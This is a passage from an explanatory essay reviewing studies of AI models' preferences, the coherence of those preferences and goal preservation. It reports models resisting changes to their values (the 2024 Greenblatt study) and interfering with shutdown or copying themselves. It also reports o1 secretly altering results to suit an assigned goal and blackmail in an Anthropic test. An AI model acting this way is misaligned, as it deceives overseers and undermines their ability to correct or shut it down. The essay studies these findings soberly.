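Mazeika and colleagues tested models' attitudes to value change by including futures in which the model's own preferences had reversed. Suppose a model gives world peace a utility of 3, a parrot 1 and a kayak 0.9. A future in which it prefers the parrot to peace reverses a gap of 2, while one in which it prefers the kayak to the parrot reverses a gap of only 0.1. If the model prefers to keep its current values, it should rank the first future lower. Larger models showed this pattern more strongly, so they were less willing to accept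 big changes to their values. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

Another possible explanation, much like the one for Gandhi's refusal of the pill, is that a model would object to any AI that preferred a parrot to peace, not just its own future self. Asking the model about a different AI whose preferences had reversed would help to separate the two explanations.

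The method has also drawn criticism. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that GPT-4o valued lives in different countries equally when it could give a neutral answer, and unequally only when it had to choose one option. That experiment didn't cover value change, but Mazeika and colleagues also used forced choices in their questions about it.

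Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences stay consistent when the outcomes vary. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. If a model prefers saving a forest to receiving a kayak, it should prefer saving a larger forest at least as strongly. A model passed a comparison only if its preference never weakened as the outcome improved.

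Across 16 model set-ups, the average pass rate was 59.5%, although the models nearly always ranked the seven versions correctly when they compared them directly with one another. The largest model in the GPT-5.4 family wasn't the most coherent:

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

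The test is so strict that one changed answer in 20 can make a model fail. The models' preferences usually did strengthen overall as the outcomes improved. The results fit a model with rough preferences better than one with no preferences or one with an exact utility function.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Revealed Preferences* that more capable models were more coherent, in that they had fewer circular preferences. They had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then start on the chosen task, so that each choice had a consequence. This needn't contradict Ajayi and colleagues, who used a harder test and compared model sizes within one family. A model can avoid circular preferences among ordinary tasks and still be inconsistent when the options change slightly.

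Some of the preferences were unexpected. Models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, and more capable models showed this tendency more strongly. Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't easily explain many of these preferences, since it often rewards models for doing tedious work. Similarly, a mind trained to calculate pi could turn out to prefer doing something else.

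A preference between two outcomes counts as a goal here only if it steers what a system does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether the preferences of seven models steer their work. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities to the models' choices between outcomes, and these utilities correctly predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated texts from Chinese. Zhou and Ackerman told the model in each prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. The model had ranked this outcome high in some cases and low in others.

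AI judges that didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since they produced the preferred version 76.8% of the time when urged to make an effort. They did worse when winning would fund something harmful.

The rewards in Zhou and Ackerman's study were policies and lives saved, not protection from retraining, so a model might still work harder to keep its own values. The clearest evidence that models try to do this is a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and others, cited by Arike and colleagues, which found that models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values without being told to. Such behaviour is more direct evidence for the goal-preservation argument than answers to a questionnaire.

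### Weights, conversation or character

A system trying to preserve itself would need some idea of what had to survive. For a language model, that could be at least three things. The first is the weights, a file that a company can copy and run on many machines at once. The second is a conversation, which is one use of that file. The third is a character, such as the assistant Claude, which is a way of behaving that appears in many conversations and might carry over to new weights.

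Ajayi and colleagues describe a disagreement about the last of these. Some researchers regard a language model as a mixture of countless possible characters with no stable identity. Others have found that particular characters correspond to stable patterns inside the model.

Arike and colleagues' experiments help to separate the influence of a model's weights from that of the conversation record. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued a record written by GPT-4o mini, it made some investments that went against its goal, which it never did when continuing its own. GPT-4o mini kept to the goal better when it continued Claude's record. Most of the individual differences weren't statistically significant, and Claude kept to the goal much better than GPT-4o mini in both cases. So the goal seems to depend on both the weights and the record, but the experiments don't show which, if either, a model regards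 as itself.

Mazeika and colleagues asked models about various outcomes, some of which involved an AI reproducing, with copies that resembled it to different degrees. They scored each of these outcomes by multiplying the resemblance by the benefit to reproduction, and found that models moderately preferred outcomes with higher scores. This is what one would expect from a system that cared more about having similar successors than about any one machine, but the models were only answering questions about imaginary futures.

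Much of what a model prefers might remain if its weights were replaced. In Wang and colleagues' study, the typical correlation between two models' rankings of question types was about 0.79, and many of the pairs combined models from different companies. A competitor's model could be an acceptable successor to a model that cared only that somebody kept explaining concepts and troubleshooting.

Developers have begun to take models' preferences into account. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos include tests of which tasks the models choose. They cover how helpful, harmless, difficult and urgent a task is and how much agency it involves, but not whether a model would accept being modified or retired.

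In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its retired models. How much that would matter to a model depends on what it wants to preserve. The commitment would suit a model that identified with its weights, but it wouldn't keep any conversation going. A model that identified with its character might be content with a successor that behaved the same way, even if the old weights were gone. A model with goal D would gain nothing from stored weights unless someone ran them again.

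### From language models to a superintelligence

Obeying an instruction can look like self-preservation. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews tests in which several models interfered with their own shutdown or tried to copy themselves. A model told to finish a job has a reason to keep running until the job is done, even if it places no value on its own survival. Thorstad considers the evidence too narrow to support fears of catastrophe, partly because clearer instructions can remove the resistance to shutdown. A better test would offer the model a replacement that was certain to finish the job, so that the job no longer gave it a reason to keep running.

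Models also misbehave in pursuit of an assigned goal when their survival isn't at stake. Chin describes a test in which OpenAI's o1 model had an assigned goal that conflicted with what the user wanted. In 19% of runs, it appeared to work normally but secretly changed the results to suit that goal.

Language models have also learned from human writing, which includes stories about machines that refuse to die and the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom. A model that objects to a change in its values may be repeating what it has read. Chin reports that Anthropic greatly reduced blackmail in one of its tests by training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI. This suggests that such material can affect a model's behaviour.

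Resistance to shutdown could still be harmful if an AI learned it from novels, but it would be weaker evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis, which predicts that an agent would work out from its own goal that survival is useful. A mind with goal D that had never read about AI would be a much better test.

Small changes in wording can also change the results. In Menon and colleagues' simulation, GPT-5 mini kept perfectly to its goal only when the prompt stated that the budget included shares it already held. Some models showed signs of detecting that they were being tested. If a model's preference depends on the format of the question, the model may have no settled goal to preserve.

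None of these experiments on drift or preferences let a model rewrite its own weights. The argument for goal preservation is about an agent that foresees how such a change would affect its later choices and judges the result by its present goal. A model can choose between two options in a questionnaire without doing either of these things.

The failures of present models are no more reliable as a guide to a superintelligence than their apparent successes. GPT-4o mini lost track of its goal under pressure that hardly affected models released about a year later, and a superintelligence would presumably keep track of its goal even more easily.
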